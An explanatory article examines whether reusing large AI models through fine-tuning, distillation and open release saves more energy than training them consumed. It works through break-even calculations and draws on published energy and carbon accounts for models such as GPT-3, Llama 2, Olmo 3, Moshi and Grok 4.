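# The energy cost of training large AI models and the savings from reusing them

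## The claim that a trained model pays for itself

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text, and what it writes depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Setting those numbers takes a great deal of electricity, all of it used before anyone can use the finished model. Many developers defend this energy use as an investment. They argue that when one organisation trains a large model, others can adapt it or train smaller models on its output, and eventually save more energy than the original training used. People have made this argument for about as long as others have worried about the energy used in training. Whether it is right depends on a few quantities, some of which researchers have measured and some of which they have only guessed.

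### Training, adapting and running a model

Training starts from random parameters. The developer feeds text through the model, compares its prediction of each next token (a word or a piece of one) with the actual token, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This continues for hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. The broad first stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. The final training run is the one that produces the released model. Development compute is the computing used for the experiments, failed runs and tuning that led to it. Upfront cost is everything spent to make a model before anyone reuses it, including development compute.

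A downstream developer is someone who builds a further model or application from an existing model or its outputs. The classic method is fine-tuning, which is further training of the base model on a smaller, more specific dataset. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives the usual amount as thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer can also have a model write or label training data, called synthetic data, and train another model on it. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models allows both, according to Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. Reuse takes the least energy when the developer does no training and only writes instructions, and perhaps a few examples, into the prompt, which leaves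 the model's parameters unchanged.

Running a finished model (inference) takes about a third as much calculation per token as training it, but every query uses additional energy after training ends.

### From calculation to electricity and carbon

Compute is the amount of calculation done. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, or in GPU-hours, each of which is one graphics chip working for one hour. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 300 billion tokens. Each parameter needs about six operations per token, two to make the prediction (an addition and a multiplication) and four to work out the adjustment. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues left attention out of this count because it typically adds less than 10%.

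Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recommended this unit in *Green AI* because it does not depend on the hardware, so laboratories with different chips can compare their work. It is a poor guide to electricity use, though, because it leaves out memory use and because two implementations of the same model can differ widely in the work they do. Calculating electricity use requires knowing how long the hardware ran and how much power it drew.

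*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) converts GPU-hours into energy and emissions for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger base model, with 32 billion parameters, took 1.12 million GPU-hours. The published totals imply an average of about 650 watts per chip, or 725 megawatt-hours (MWh; one MWh is 1,000 kilowatt-hours) in total. Multiplying by 1.74 to include the rest of the servers and other computing equipment gives 1,262 MWh. Multiplying that by 1.2, the power usage effectiveness (PUE), to include cooling and other data-centre overhead gives 1,515 MWh. The grid supplying the site in Texas emits 0.332 kg of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, so the total is 503 tonnes of CO₂.

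Published figures differ at each of these steps. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first Llama models, multiplied GPU-hours by chip power and PUE but left out the rest of the server. That formula would put the same Olmo 3 run at 870 MWh, 43% lower. Carbon varies even more. In *Sustainability of TSFM Deployment and Pretraining*, Luc, Lemonnier and Redko (2026) used a grid that emits 0.056 kg per kilowatt-hour. On that grid, the 503 tonnes would fall to 85. Energy is therefore the safer measure of whether reuse saves anything, because moving to a cleaner grid can cut carbon without saving energy.

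### Where the argument came from

The worry dates from June 2019, when Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum published *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. (Emma Strubell is also one of the three researchers behind the Olmo 3 accounts.) They measured power draw while training several language models and scaled the readings up to full runs. They estimated that training BERT, a Google model that many teams were then adapting, used 1,507 kilowatt-hours and emitted 1,438 pounds of CO₂, roughly as much as one passenger's flight across the United States. Their most famous figure was 626,155 pounds for an automated search for a better network design, about five times the 126,000 pounds a car emits over its lifetime, including fuel. Researchers later corrected the search figure sharply downwards.

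Strubell and colleagues' log of one of their own projects is less famous but more relevant to reuse. Training the model once took about $5 of electricity, while developing it took 4,789 training jobs over six months and nearly $10,000 of electricity. Most of the bill came from repeated training, which reuse could reduce.

Schwartz and colleagues drew that conclusion a month later. They described the cost of a research result as proportional to the product of the cost of processing one example, the number of examples, and the number of experiments. They called publishing pretrained models "a green success" because it saves others from retraining them. In their terms, a team that starts from a published model needs far fewer examples but may still run many experiments.

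The most commonly cited version of this claim is a short passage on energy in the GPT-3 paper. Training GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), against tens for a version of GPT-2. Brown and colleagues argued that readers should also consider how those resources are "amortized over the lifetime of a model", that is, spread across all its later uses and fine-tunings. In support, they said that generating 100 pages of text with the full model took on the order of 0.4 kilowatt-hours, and that distillation could turn one large model into more efficient ones for particular jobs. Both points are reasonable, but neither measures a saving. The passage doesn't count uses or estimate what users would otherwise have done. It also gives the training total in units of calculation, so comparing it with the 0.4 kilowatt-hours requires further assumptions.

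Meta tied the argument to open release, which means publishing a model's parameters for others to download. The *LLaMA* paper estimated that developing the models used 2,638 MWh, and Meta hoped that releasing them would reduce future emissions "since the training is already done". Five months later, in *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported 3.3 million GPU-hours and 539 tonnes of CO₂. They stated as fact that because of the open release the pretraining costs "do not need to be incurred by others", "saving more global resources".

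Two details in the same paper seem to weaken that claim. First, the 539 tonnes cover four sizes of model, and Meta held one back because it lacked time to test its safety. That model accounts for 29% of the emissions, and nobody outside Meta could reuse it at the time. Second, Meta pretrained Llama 2 as a new family, on 40% more data, although it already had its first LLaMA models and Touvron and colleagues list BLOOM and Falcon as other public releases. Having a model available evidently does not stop people, including its own developers, from using the energy to train another.

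Later sources make much the same claim. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes a fully open model with 65 billion parameters, expresses the belief that openness can reduce "unnecessary repetition of work". *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2025), an article on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, presents open source as a gain for sustainability. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) takes the idea furthest, with one model that is expensive to train but serves every later task. Saroufim's blog essay *The Moral Energy Case for Large Language Models* is the most combative. It calls the comparison with a car disingenuous because thousands of engineers can go on to retrain the same model. Meta's own position has meanwhile become less clear-cut. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, from the commentator's newsletter AI Central, reports that in April 2026 the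 company shipped its first closed model, Muse Spark, whose parameters outsiders cannot download and adapt.

### Five premises

In most of these places the argument takes up a sentence or two. It needs five things to be true.

1. The upfront cost is a known quantity. Developers who publish anything usually publish the final training run, and for Olmo 3 Morrison and colleagues found that final runs made up only about 18% of the GPU-hours.
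2. Each reuse saves compute against a baseline. The baseline is what the downstream developer would have done, and spent, had the large model not existed.
3. Enough people reuse the model before a newer one replaces it.
4. Running the reused model does not eat the saving. *Foundational values for foundation models* (2026) grants large general-purpose models a distinct advantage in training, and sets against it their size and their inefficiency at any particular job.
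5. People do not spend the saving on more AI. The loss of part of a saving in this way is called rebound. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, in *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives*, count more than 50,000 published derivatives of Meta's Llama 3 models, with fine-tunes taking between 1 and 500 GPU-hours each. Nobody tracks the total.

### The balance and the break-even count

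Write U for the upfront cost, B for what a given reuser would have spent under the baseline, and R for what the same reuser spends with the large model to hand. Then

net saving = sum over all reusers of (B − R) − U

If every reuse saves the same amount, the net saving reaches zero when the number of reuses equals

break-even count = U ÷ (B − R)

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 MWh to train a large model. Another developer who needs a specialised model could train one from scratch with 12 MWh or adapt the large one with 2 MWh. Each reuse saves 10 MWh, so it takes 100 reuses to offset the energy used to train the large model. With 50 reuses, total energy use is 500 MWh higher than it would have been without the large model, and with 300 it is 2,000 MWh lower.

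Each row of the table after the first changes one of these numbers to reflect a different premise and keeps the rest the same. The fivefold increase is roughly what Morrison and colleagues found for Olmo 3 when they added development to the final runs. The other changes, like the case itself, are invented.

| Change to the invented case | Upfront cost (MWh) | Average saving per reuse (MWh) | Break-even count |
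|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 12 − 2 = 10 | 100 |
| Upfront cost includes development compute | 5,000 | 10 | 500 |
| Reusers would have adapted an older model for 4 MWh | 1,000 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 500 |
| Half the reusers would have trained nothing | 1,000 | (10 − 2) ÷ 2 = 4 | 250 |
| Reused model needs 8 MWh more to run over its working life | 1,000 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 500 |
| Reused model needs 10 MWh more to run | 1,000 | 0 | never |

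Including development compute and using the older model as the baseline together raise the count to 2,500. The row for reusers who would have trained nothing shows how rebound enters the formula. B is zero for them, so each reuse adds 2 MWh to energy use, however useful the resulting model may be. A long list of derivatives is therefore weak evidence of energy saved unless one knows how many of them replaced another training run.

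People sometimes confuse the break-even count with the parity point, the number of queries at which running a model has used as much energy as training it. At GPT-3's 0.4 kilowatt-hours per 100 pages, the hypothetical model that took 1,000 MWh to train would reach parity after 250 million pages. We can't tell from this whether the model saves energy, because the calculation doesn't include a baseline.

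Researchers have calculated break-even counts, mostly for small models. In the environmental chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Henderson, Gillespie and Jurafsky worked out a hypothetical example for BERT. They took its upfront energy from Strubell and colleagues and compared using BERT with training a new model for every task. BERT used less energy in total after about 80 tasks, which implies a saving of about 19 kilowatt-hours per task. They warned that some models may never beat a given baseline, however many tasks share the upfront energy.

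The break-even count can also vary widely with the task. *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT* (2023) reports using 188 kilowatt-hours to distill BERT into a smaller model that takes less energy to fine-tune. It estimates that saving that much energy takes anywhere from 86 to 47,000 fine-tunings. The high figure is for a tiny dataset on which each run saves about 0.004 kilowatt-hours. The low figure looks optimistic. Fine-tuning the smaller model on the larger dataset took 0.48 kilowatt-hours, and if that is about half of what the original model used, the count should be nearer 400.

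Luc and colleagues come closest to testing the full balance, including the carbon from running the models, although they studied forecasting rather than language. They compared Chronos-2, a general forecasting model that needs no retraining, with small conventional models that an operator trains separately for each industrial machine and retrains every six months. With daily forecasts for 5,000 machines, Chronos-2 made up for its upfront carbon in under three months. This took 18 months with 1,000 machines and 15 years with 100, and with 10 machines it had still not broken even after a century. More frequent forecasts shortened the time. With 1,000 machines, Chronos-2 broke even within the first month when forecasts were hourly, but took 49 months when they were weekly.

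Their upfront figure is a lower bound, however. Chronos-2's developers have not disclosed the actual training emissions, so Luc and colleagues measured one training step and scaled it up to 200,000 steps, which gives only about 66 grams of CO₂. In their scenario with no retraining, break-even for 1,000 machines takes 22 months. If the true upfront emissions were ten times higher, it would take about 18 years.

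## What the cost of making a model includes

Developers choose which activities to count in a model's upfront carbon, so even a published figure for Chronos-2 would have left it unclear what was included. Environmental accountants call this choice the system boundary. The narrowest boundary in common use includes only the final training run. Wider ones add development compute, the generation of synthetic training data and the manufacture of the chips. For Olmo 3, the widest of these boundaries gives a total 6.6 times that of the narrowest.

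### From chip readings to data-centre energy

Morrison and colleagues logged GPU power draw more than once a second during the training of Olmo 3. They then multiplied the GPU energy by 1.74 to account for other computing equipment and by 1.2 for data-centre overhead, a combined factor of about 2.09. They therefore measured slightly less than half of the energy they report and inferred the rest.

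The 1.2 came from the company that hosts the cluster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how much compute AI companies use, got the 1.74 by multiplying 1.53, for the other components inside each server, by 1.14, for the switches and management machines that connect servers. It calculated both factors from Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems at peak load, whereas Olmo 3 trained on older H100 chips.

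Independent measurements suggest that the factor is about right when the chips are busy. Each GPU drew about 649 watts while pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model, so a server with eight of them would draw about 7.9 kilowatts after multiplying by 1.53. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data for servers of this kind. Nvidia rates such a server at 10.2 kilowatts. Even the most demanding training jobs averaged no more than 76% of that, or about 7.8 kilowatts. (They also found that estimates based on rated power are off by 27–37%, which is a good reason to prefer readings.)

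The factor of 1.74 is less accurate when GPUs are waiting. In the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, one group of GPUs wrote answers and another used them to update the model. The second group was idle about three quarters of the time and drew only 130–220 watts per chip. Multiplying such a low reading by 1.74 also lowers the estimate for memory and fans, even though they keep running. The Olmo 3 figure for this stage is probably a little low as a result, though the stage is a small part of the total. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes constant power for those parts in its study of the speech model Moshi.

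### Widening the boundary for Olmo 3

Each row of this table adds one activity to the row above it. Morrison and colleagues give the carbon for every category, but they give the energy only for the final runs and for the whole project, about 12.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh; one GWh is 1,000 MWh). The other energy figures are the carbon figures divided by the 0.332 kg per kilowatt-hour they used. The last column is based on the invented saving of 10 MWh per reuse from the earlier example.

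| Inside the boundary | Energy (MWh) | Carbon (tonnes of CO₂) | Multiple of the final runs' carbon | Break-even count at 10 MWh per reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1,947 | 647 | 1.0 | 195 |
| + development compute | about 10,250 | 3,404 | 5.3 | about 1,025 |
| + synthetic data generation | about 12,290 | 4,079 | 6.3 | about 1,230 |
| + hardware manufacture | no figure | 4,251 | 6.6 | no figure |

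The first row already covers more than many developers publish. It includes both the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models and the two variants of each, although the base models that the variants share account for about 94% of the energy.

Development compute makes the largest difference to the total. It includes tuning, failed runs and ablations, which are experiments that remove one ingredient to find out what it contributes. Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours (82.2%) and 80.9% of the GPU energy. Morrison and colleagues conclude that reporting only the final runs understates the impact by a factor of about five. That factor excludes data generation and hardware, and their carbon total of 4,251 tonnes is 6.6 times the 647 tonnes from the final runs.

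The experiments were spread unevenly over the stages of training. After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through several shorter stages. In mid-training, the model continued learning from more carefully chosen text. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of good answers, and preference optimisation used pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote answers, a program checked them, and training reinforced whatever led to the correct ones.

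| Stage | Final runs (thousand GPU-hours) | Development (thousand GPU-hours) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285 | 2,790 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62 | 2,419 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21 | 278 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 2 | 65 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 36 | 467 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning: writing answers | 80 | 830 | 91.3% |

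A stage with a high development share did not necessarily use much energy. Pretraining has the lowest development share, but its experiments took about 41% of all development GPU-hours, more than those of any other stage. Preference optimisation has one of the highest shares and took about 1%. Mid-training's final runs were small, but the team used 39 times as many GPU-hours deciding what to put in them as on the runs themselves. Morrison and colleagues attribute this to the choices of data and settings at every stage, each of which needs testing. By their count, a project that only pretrains goes through one major development cycle, while theirs went through at least six.

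Synthetic data generation used about 2,030 MWh, slightly more than all the final runs together. The team produced the data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer in Tennessee with AMD chips, and counted each chip as two GPUs drawing 200 watts apiece. This gives 4.9 million GPU-hours, which are not comparable with hours on an H100. The energy figure is also rougher than the others, because the calculation evidently applied the Texas cluster's overheads and electricity grid to a machine in Tennessee. Multiplying the hours by 200 watts, by 2.09 and by 0.332 kg per kilowatt-hour gives exactly the published 675 tonnes of emissions. If other developers' models wrote some of the data, the figure also excludes the energy used to train those models.

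### Manufacturing the chips

Hardware manufacture is the smallest and least certain addition for Olmo 3, at 172 tonnes, or 4% of the total. Nvidia does not publish the emissions from making its GPUs, so the Olmo researchers started from an older estimate of 3,700 kg of CO₂ for a server with eight GPUs, or 463 kg per GPU. Spread over four years of continuous use, that is 0.013 kg per GPU-hour. They applied this rate to every GPU-hour in the project, including those on Frontier's AMD chips.

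However, chips are not always in use. López-Rauhut and colleagues assumed that they are used 60% of the time over four years, which assigns more of the manufacturing emissions to each hour of use and raises the 172 tonnes to about 290.

Manufacturing accounts for a larger share of emissions where electricity is clean. On the grid that Luc and colleagues used, at 0.056 kg per kilowatt-hour, generating the electricity for Olmo 3 would have emitted about 690 tonnes, and the same 172 tonnes from manufacturing would be 20% of the total. Newkirk and colleagues cite a life-cycle assessment of Google's own AI chips in which operation accounted for 90% of emissions in the standard case and 70% after allowing for purchases of zero-carbon power.

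Manufacturing's share of emissions can be much higher for small users. In *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) followed one server with one GPU, training an image classifier in Germany over six years. Manufacturing accounted for 994 kg of CO₂, which was about half of all emissions when the GPU was busy 30% of the time at the start and about a quarter when it was busy 90% of the time. They present these figures as orders of magnitude, and a single lightly used machine is weak evidence about a large cluster. The result is still relevant to the reuse argument because many downstream developers work on similar machines.

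Leaving hardware manufacture out of an energy balance probably makes little difference. In the Moshi study, manufacture made up a small part of the primary energy (the energy taken from nature, before losses in power stations) and a larger part of the emissions, mainly because chip factories release fluorinated gases. The omission matters more in a carbon balance for a model trained on a clean grid.

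Some researchers include even more activities. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022) estimated the emissions of a project to train a very large Arabic language model from data collection onward, including storage, staff and the effects of an international collaboration. Research and development, storage and staff together made up 35% of the footprint. Morrison and colleagues do not count staff or storage as separate items.

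### How much development a project needs

The ratio of development to final runs varies between projects, so Olmo 3's ratio can't be applied to others. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much of the same group, covers previous OLMo models with between 20 million and 13 billion parameters. Development took 813 runs and 459 MWh, and the final runs took 913 MWh. Development therefore used about half as much energy as the final runs, or about a third of the total.

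The 2026 paper restates this result as roughly 50% of total compute and describes a rise from 50% to 82%. The 2025 figures imply a lower starting point, and so a larger increase. Development's share rose from 33% to 81% of energy use, and from about 41% (680,000 of 1.65 million) to 82% of GPU-hours.

Olmo 3's reported emissions were more than eight times those of the earlier series, 4,251 tonnes of carbon against 493. But the earlier study counted only the GPUs and the data-centre overhead, while the Olmo 3 total also includes the factor of 1.74. Without that factor, Olmo 3 emitted about five times as much.

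Moshi, a model for real-time spoken conversation, is at the far end of the range. Kyutai, an open-science laboratory in France, built it over nine months and gave López-Rauhut and colleagues the training logs. The whole project took about 3 million GPU-hours and 5 GWh. Training the final models took less than 4% of the compute, while design and tuning took 71%, ablations and safety analyses 11%, failed runs 10% and debugging 3.9%.

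López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the final run's low share of compute partly to novelty. The final run took 15.5% of the compute for Moshi's ordinary language model component, for which the laboratory could follow established recipes, but only 3.9% for pretraining the speech model itself. They also point out that Kyutai had only just been founded. An older laboratory would have drawn on earlier projects, whose energy isn't counted in the new model's total.

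The break-even count also depends on whether reuse spares people the experiments as well as the final run. In the earlier invented case (1,000 MWh upfront, 12 MWh to start from scratch, 2 MWh to adapt), including development compute for the large model raised the count from 100 to 500. But a developer who starts from scratch also has to experiment, so it is inconsistent to include development compute for the large model and leave it out for the model that reuse replaces. If development multiplies all three figures by five, the count returns to 100. If adapting takes no extra experiments, so that only the first two figures are multiplied, the count falls to about 86.

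Kyutai needed a second speech model to produce training data for Moshi, and made it as a variant of Moshi with slightly changed later training. In the stage that refines a pretrained model, the final run accounted for 0.9% of the compute used for Moshi and 10.6% of the compute used for the variant. Starting from a finished design greatly reduced the experimentation needed, at least for the people who had just made that design. Outsiders who know the model less well might save less.

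### What company accounts show

The largest developers do not publish logs like these. Denain and Wu (2026) used financial records instead in their Epoch AI article, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They compared a company's spending on research and development compute with what the final training runs of its released models would have cost. The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, came from documents the companies filed before going public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

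The cost of the final runs had to come from estimates. For each model, Denain and Wu took the number of operations used in training and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. The calculation assumed utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. It was repeated 50,000 times with values drawn at random. Because companies pay for a model's compute months before releasing it, the calculation matched each year of spending with the models released in a year that began one quarter later.

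Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in research compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Epoch AI's earlier figure for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6% of $5 billion. Denain and Wu wondered whether companies that follow the leaders can skip some experiments, but three companies are too few to tell.

The exact percentages are sensitive to assumptions. The figures for OpenAI's spending come from documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists saw. They showed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research in 2024. The final runs' share would be 8% if the cost were spread over three years and 12% if it were not spread.

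The share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs depends on the video model Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share drops to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. The total may also be too low, since Epoch AI separately lists $142 million of research compute for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 alone, about the same as Denain and Wu's figure for a full year. Still, none of these corrections brings final runs close to half of the spending.

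These shares of cost do not translate directly into shares of energy. A rented GPU costs the same whether it is computing or idle while an engineer fixes a bug, but it draws much less power when idle. Denain and Wu note that research uses chips less efficiently than final runs do, so a dollar of research probably buys fewer operations. The same GPU-hour can also cost $1.50 or $3.00 with no difference in electricity use. Electricity is a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 GWh. At the $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour it assumes, the electricity would have cost $25–62 million, or 5–13% of the total.

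Olmo 3 suggests that the distortion may be modest, since development accounted for 82.2% of its GPU-hours and 80.9% of its GPU energy. But that project kept most of its chips busy even during experiments, and the gap would be wider at a company that left more of them idle.

### A frontier training run

The Grok 4 figure is one of the few detailed energy estimates for a training run at the largest scale. Epoch AI starts from 246 million GPU-hours on H100s, which have a maximum power of 700 watts, and assumes that training draws three quarters of that. It then multiplies by 2.03 to account for other hardware and by 1.2 for the data centre. The result is about 315 GWh, which Epoch AI gives as 310 GWh, or about 160 times the energy of all the final runs of Olmo 3.

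The conversion from GPU-hours to energy is probably sound, since three sets of assumptions agree to within about 20%. It comes to 1.28 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour, compared with 1.36 for pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model and about 1.5 for Moshi. The number of GPU-hours is much less certain. Epoch AI inferred it from what it knew of Grok 3's training and from xAI's public statements about how far it had scaled up, which Epoch AI calls "often vague".

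The estimate covers only the final run, not experiments, data generation or chip manufacture. Epoch AI writes elsewhere that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and models they never release as on final runs. If xAI's ratio were similar to Olmo 3's, the total for Grok 4 would be about 2,000 GWh. Treating the spending shares for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai as energy shares gives a range of about 1,400 to 3,200 GWh. These are guesses by analogy, and nobody outside xAI can check them.

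They are at least consistent with the size of the companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and it split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. If capacity grew steadily and every machine ran all year, the research half would have used about 5,000 GWh. That is an upper limit for one company's research in one year, and about 16 times the estimate for Grok 4's final run.

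Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and later models may well have needed more energy. Epoch AI finds that the power demand of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.2 each year. To show that reuse saves more energy than it took to make such a model, a developer would need an energy figure that no company has published.

### Failed runs, unreleased models and shared lessons

Some of the energy does not clearly belong to any one model. Life cycle assessment, the standard method for tracing a product's environmental impact, has two ways to deal with this. An attributional assessment counts the impacts that belong to a product, while a consequential assessment estimates what changes because the product exists. López-Rauhut and colleagues made an attributional assessment of Moshi. Whether reuse saves energy is a consequential question, so an item counts only if its energy would not have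 been used if the developers had never set out to make the model.

The energy used to make a model includes the energy used by failed runs. Kyutai discarded 42% of the training runs in its logs because of bugs, mistaken configurations or poor settings, but these runs used only 10% of the compute because it stopped most of them early. Even a run that failed because of a typing error and taught nobody anything should count, since the electricity was used in trying to make the model and a developer starting from scratch would make mistakes too.

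Whether an unreleased model's energy counts toward a released model depends on why the developer trained it. Six of the models that Morrison and colleagues list under final runs in their 2025 study were for internal experiments, and they used about 84 MWh. Moving them to development raises development's share of the energy from 33% to 40% but doesn't change the total. By contrast, Meta trained the Llama 2 model it held back as a product in its own right, and nothing suggests that the three released sizes needed it. That model's energy was part of making the Llama 2 family, so it belongs in the family's total but not in the total for any one released model.

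Energy use is hardest to allocate when one experiment informs several models. Suppose a laboratory uses 300 MWh to settle a design question and then builds three models based on the answer. Assigning all 300 MWh to the first model understates the energy behind the other two. Assigning 300 MWh to each gives a total of 900 MWh, three times what the laboratory used. Assigning a third to each gives the correct total, but the laboratory must know in advance that there will be three models, and a fourth would change every earlier figure. The consequential test also fails when applied to one model at a time. Cancelling any one model would save none of the experiment's energy, because the other two would still need the experiment, so the test would leave the 300 MWh out of all three figures. The comparison works only for the three models together, with the experiment counted once and weighed against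 the savings from all reuse of any of them.

Real projects overlap in this way. Olmo 3 followed the models in the 2025 study, and its 12.3 GWh excludes the energy used to make them. With the same allowance for the rest of the servers, the earlier work would come to about 2.4 GWh. If that work had served only to develop Olmo 3, counting it would raise Olmo 3's upfront energy use by about a fifth. The actual addition is smaller because people also used the earlier models directly, but neither study records how much of the earlier work carried over.

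## Adapting an existing model instead of training a new one

The most direct form of reuse is fine-tuning, which starts from someone else's trained parameters and so takes less compute than pretraining the same model again. But researchers have measured the energy used in fine-tuning much more often than the energy developers would have used without it.

### Why trained parameters need less training

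Fine-tuning takes the same six or so operations per parameter and token as pretraining, so

fine-tuning compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens processed

Adapting an existing model saves energy because it requires processing fewer tokens. A model with random parameters has to learn vocabulary and grammar before it can learn to sort film reviews into good and bad, while a pretrained model only has to learn the sorting. *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT* reports that the energy used by a run rose almost in proportion to the number of tokens processed, counting padding (the blank tokens that bring every text in a batch up to the length of the longest).

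The formula also shows that reuse can take more compute than training a new model, because general models are usually larger than models built for one job. If a developer could have managed with a tenth of the parameters, fine-tuning the large model saves compute only if it needs less than a tenth of the tokens that training the smaller one would. Some developers freeze most of the parameters and train only the last few layers. This removes most of the work of calculating adjustments, about four of the six operations, but it can reduce accuracy.

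In *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation*, Kocmi (2019) trained a "parent" model to translate English into Czech, then continued training it on 100,000 English–Estonian sentence pairs, which is very little data for such a model. A model trained only on the Estonian pairs scored at best 8.2 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Starting from the fully trained parent gave a score of 16.9, and starting from a parent trained for only eight hours gave 13.0.

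Transfer helped even without extra data. In one test, Kocmi trained parent and child on the same sentence pairs, changing only the direction of translation. The child beat a model trained from scratch in all eight cases, by 0.03 to 0.98 points. Kocmi took this as a strong hint that transfer works largely by giving training a better starting point, and that a larger parent dataset and, to a lesser extent, related languages also help.

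Reuse hardly shortened the Estonian model's training in this experiment. The parent trained for about three weeks on one GPU. The Estonian model then needed about 50,000 steps, a thirtieth as many as the parent, but a model trained from scratch on so little data also stops improving within 50,000 to 100,000 steps. Reuse did produce a better translator, which more training on the same sentences would not have done. The last three quarters of the parent's training added less than one point to the Estonian score, so a parent used only as a starting point could have stopped training much earlier.

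### One base and two variants

Recent energy figures are available for Olmo 3, a large language model. At each size, its developers trained one shared base model and then adapted it into two variants. Instruct answers directly, while Think first writes out a long chain of reasoning. Morrison and colleagues report the energy used in the final runs separately for each variant.

| Model size | Shared base (MWh) | Additional training for Instruct (MWh) | Additional training for Think (MWh) |
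|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 315 | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | 1,515 | 5.7 | 98 |

Training the larger base model took 268 times as much energy as the additional training for Instruct, but only 15 times as much as the additional training for Think. Reinforcement learning explains most of the difference. Think generated practice answers that averaged more than 10,000 tokens, which took 87% of the energy for its additional training. Even for Instruct, reinforcement learning used about 4.3 of the 5.7 MWh of additional training energy. That leaves about 1.3 MWh for supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, the stages closest to what most people mean by fine-tuning.

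The 5.7 MWh figure slightly understates the energy used to make Instruct from a pretrained model. Pretraining the larger model took 1,423 MWh, and the other 92 MWh of the shared base went to mid-training, extending the model to longer texts, and a round of supervised fine-tuning with reasoning examples. The team included that fine-tuning in the shared base because it also made Instruct better at mathematics and code. A developer who starts from a model that has only been pretrained would also have to do some of this additional training.

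With a separate 32-billion-parameter base for each variant, the final runs would have used about 3,130 MWh instead of 1,620. Sharing a base cut the energy by 48% at this size and saved about 1,830 MWh across both sizes. Under this baseline the break-even count is one, however much energy the base took, because the first reuse replaces an identical pretraining run. But the baseline is implausible, because a team that couldn't share a base would probably have released only one variant, or turned one into the other, rather than pretrain the same model twice.

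Models of different sizes also couldn't share parameters, so the team pretrained the 7-billion-parameter base separately from the 32-billion-parameter one. Transferring what a large model has learned to a smaller one usually requires distillation.

### Counting the experiments behind the variants

The final runs alone understate the energy used for adaptation, because the stages after pretraining needed far more experiments relative to their size. Morrison and colleagues do not divide development compute between the variants, but they report totals by stage, which allow a comparison for all the models together. The size of the gap depends on which stages count as making the base model and which as adapting it.

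| What counts as the base | What counts as adaptation | Ratio of GPU-hours, final runs only | Ratio with development compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to the shared supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning | 11.6 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |
| Pretraining and mid-training | All later stages | 9.7 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |
| Pretraining only | Everything after it | 6.4 to 1 | 0.96 to 1 |

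Including development compute narrows the gap by a factor of about 2.5 in the first two rows and eliminates it in the last. In that row, adapting the models took slightly more GPU-hours than pretraining them because of the many mid-training experiments.

These ratios exclude the 2,030 MWh used to generate synthetic data. Nearly all of that counts as adaptation energy, because the team generated the data for the stages after mid-training.

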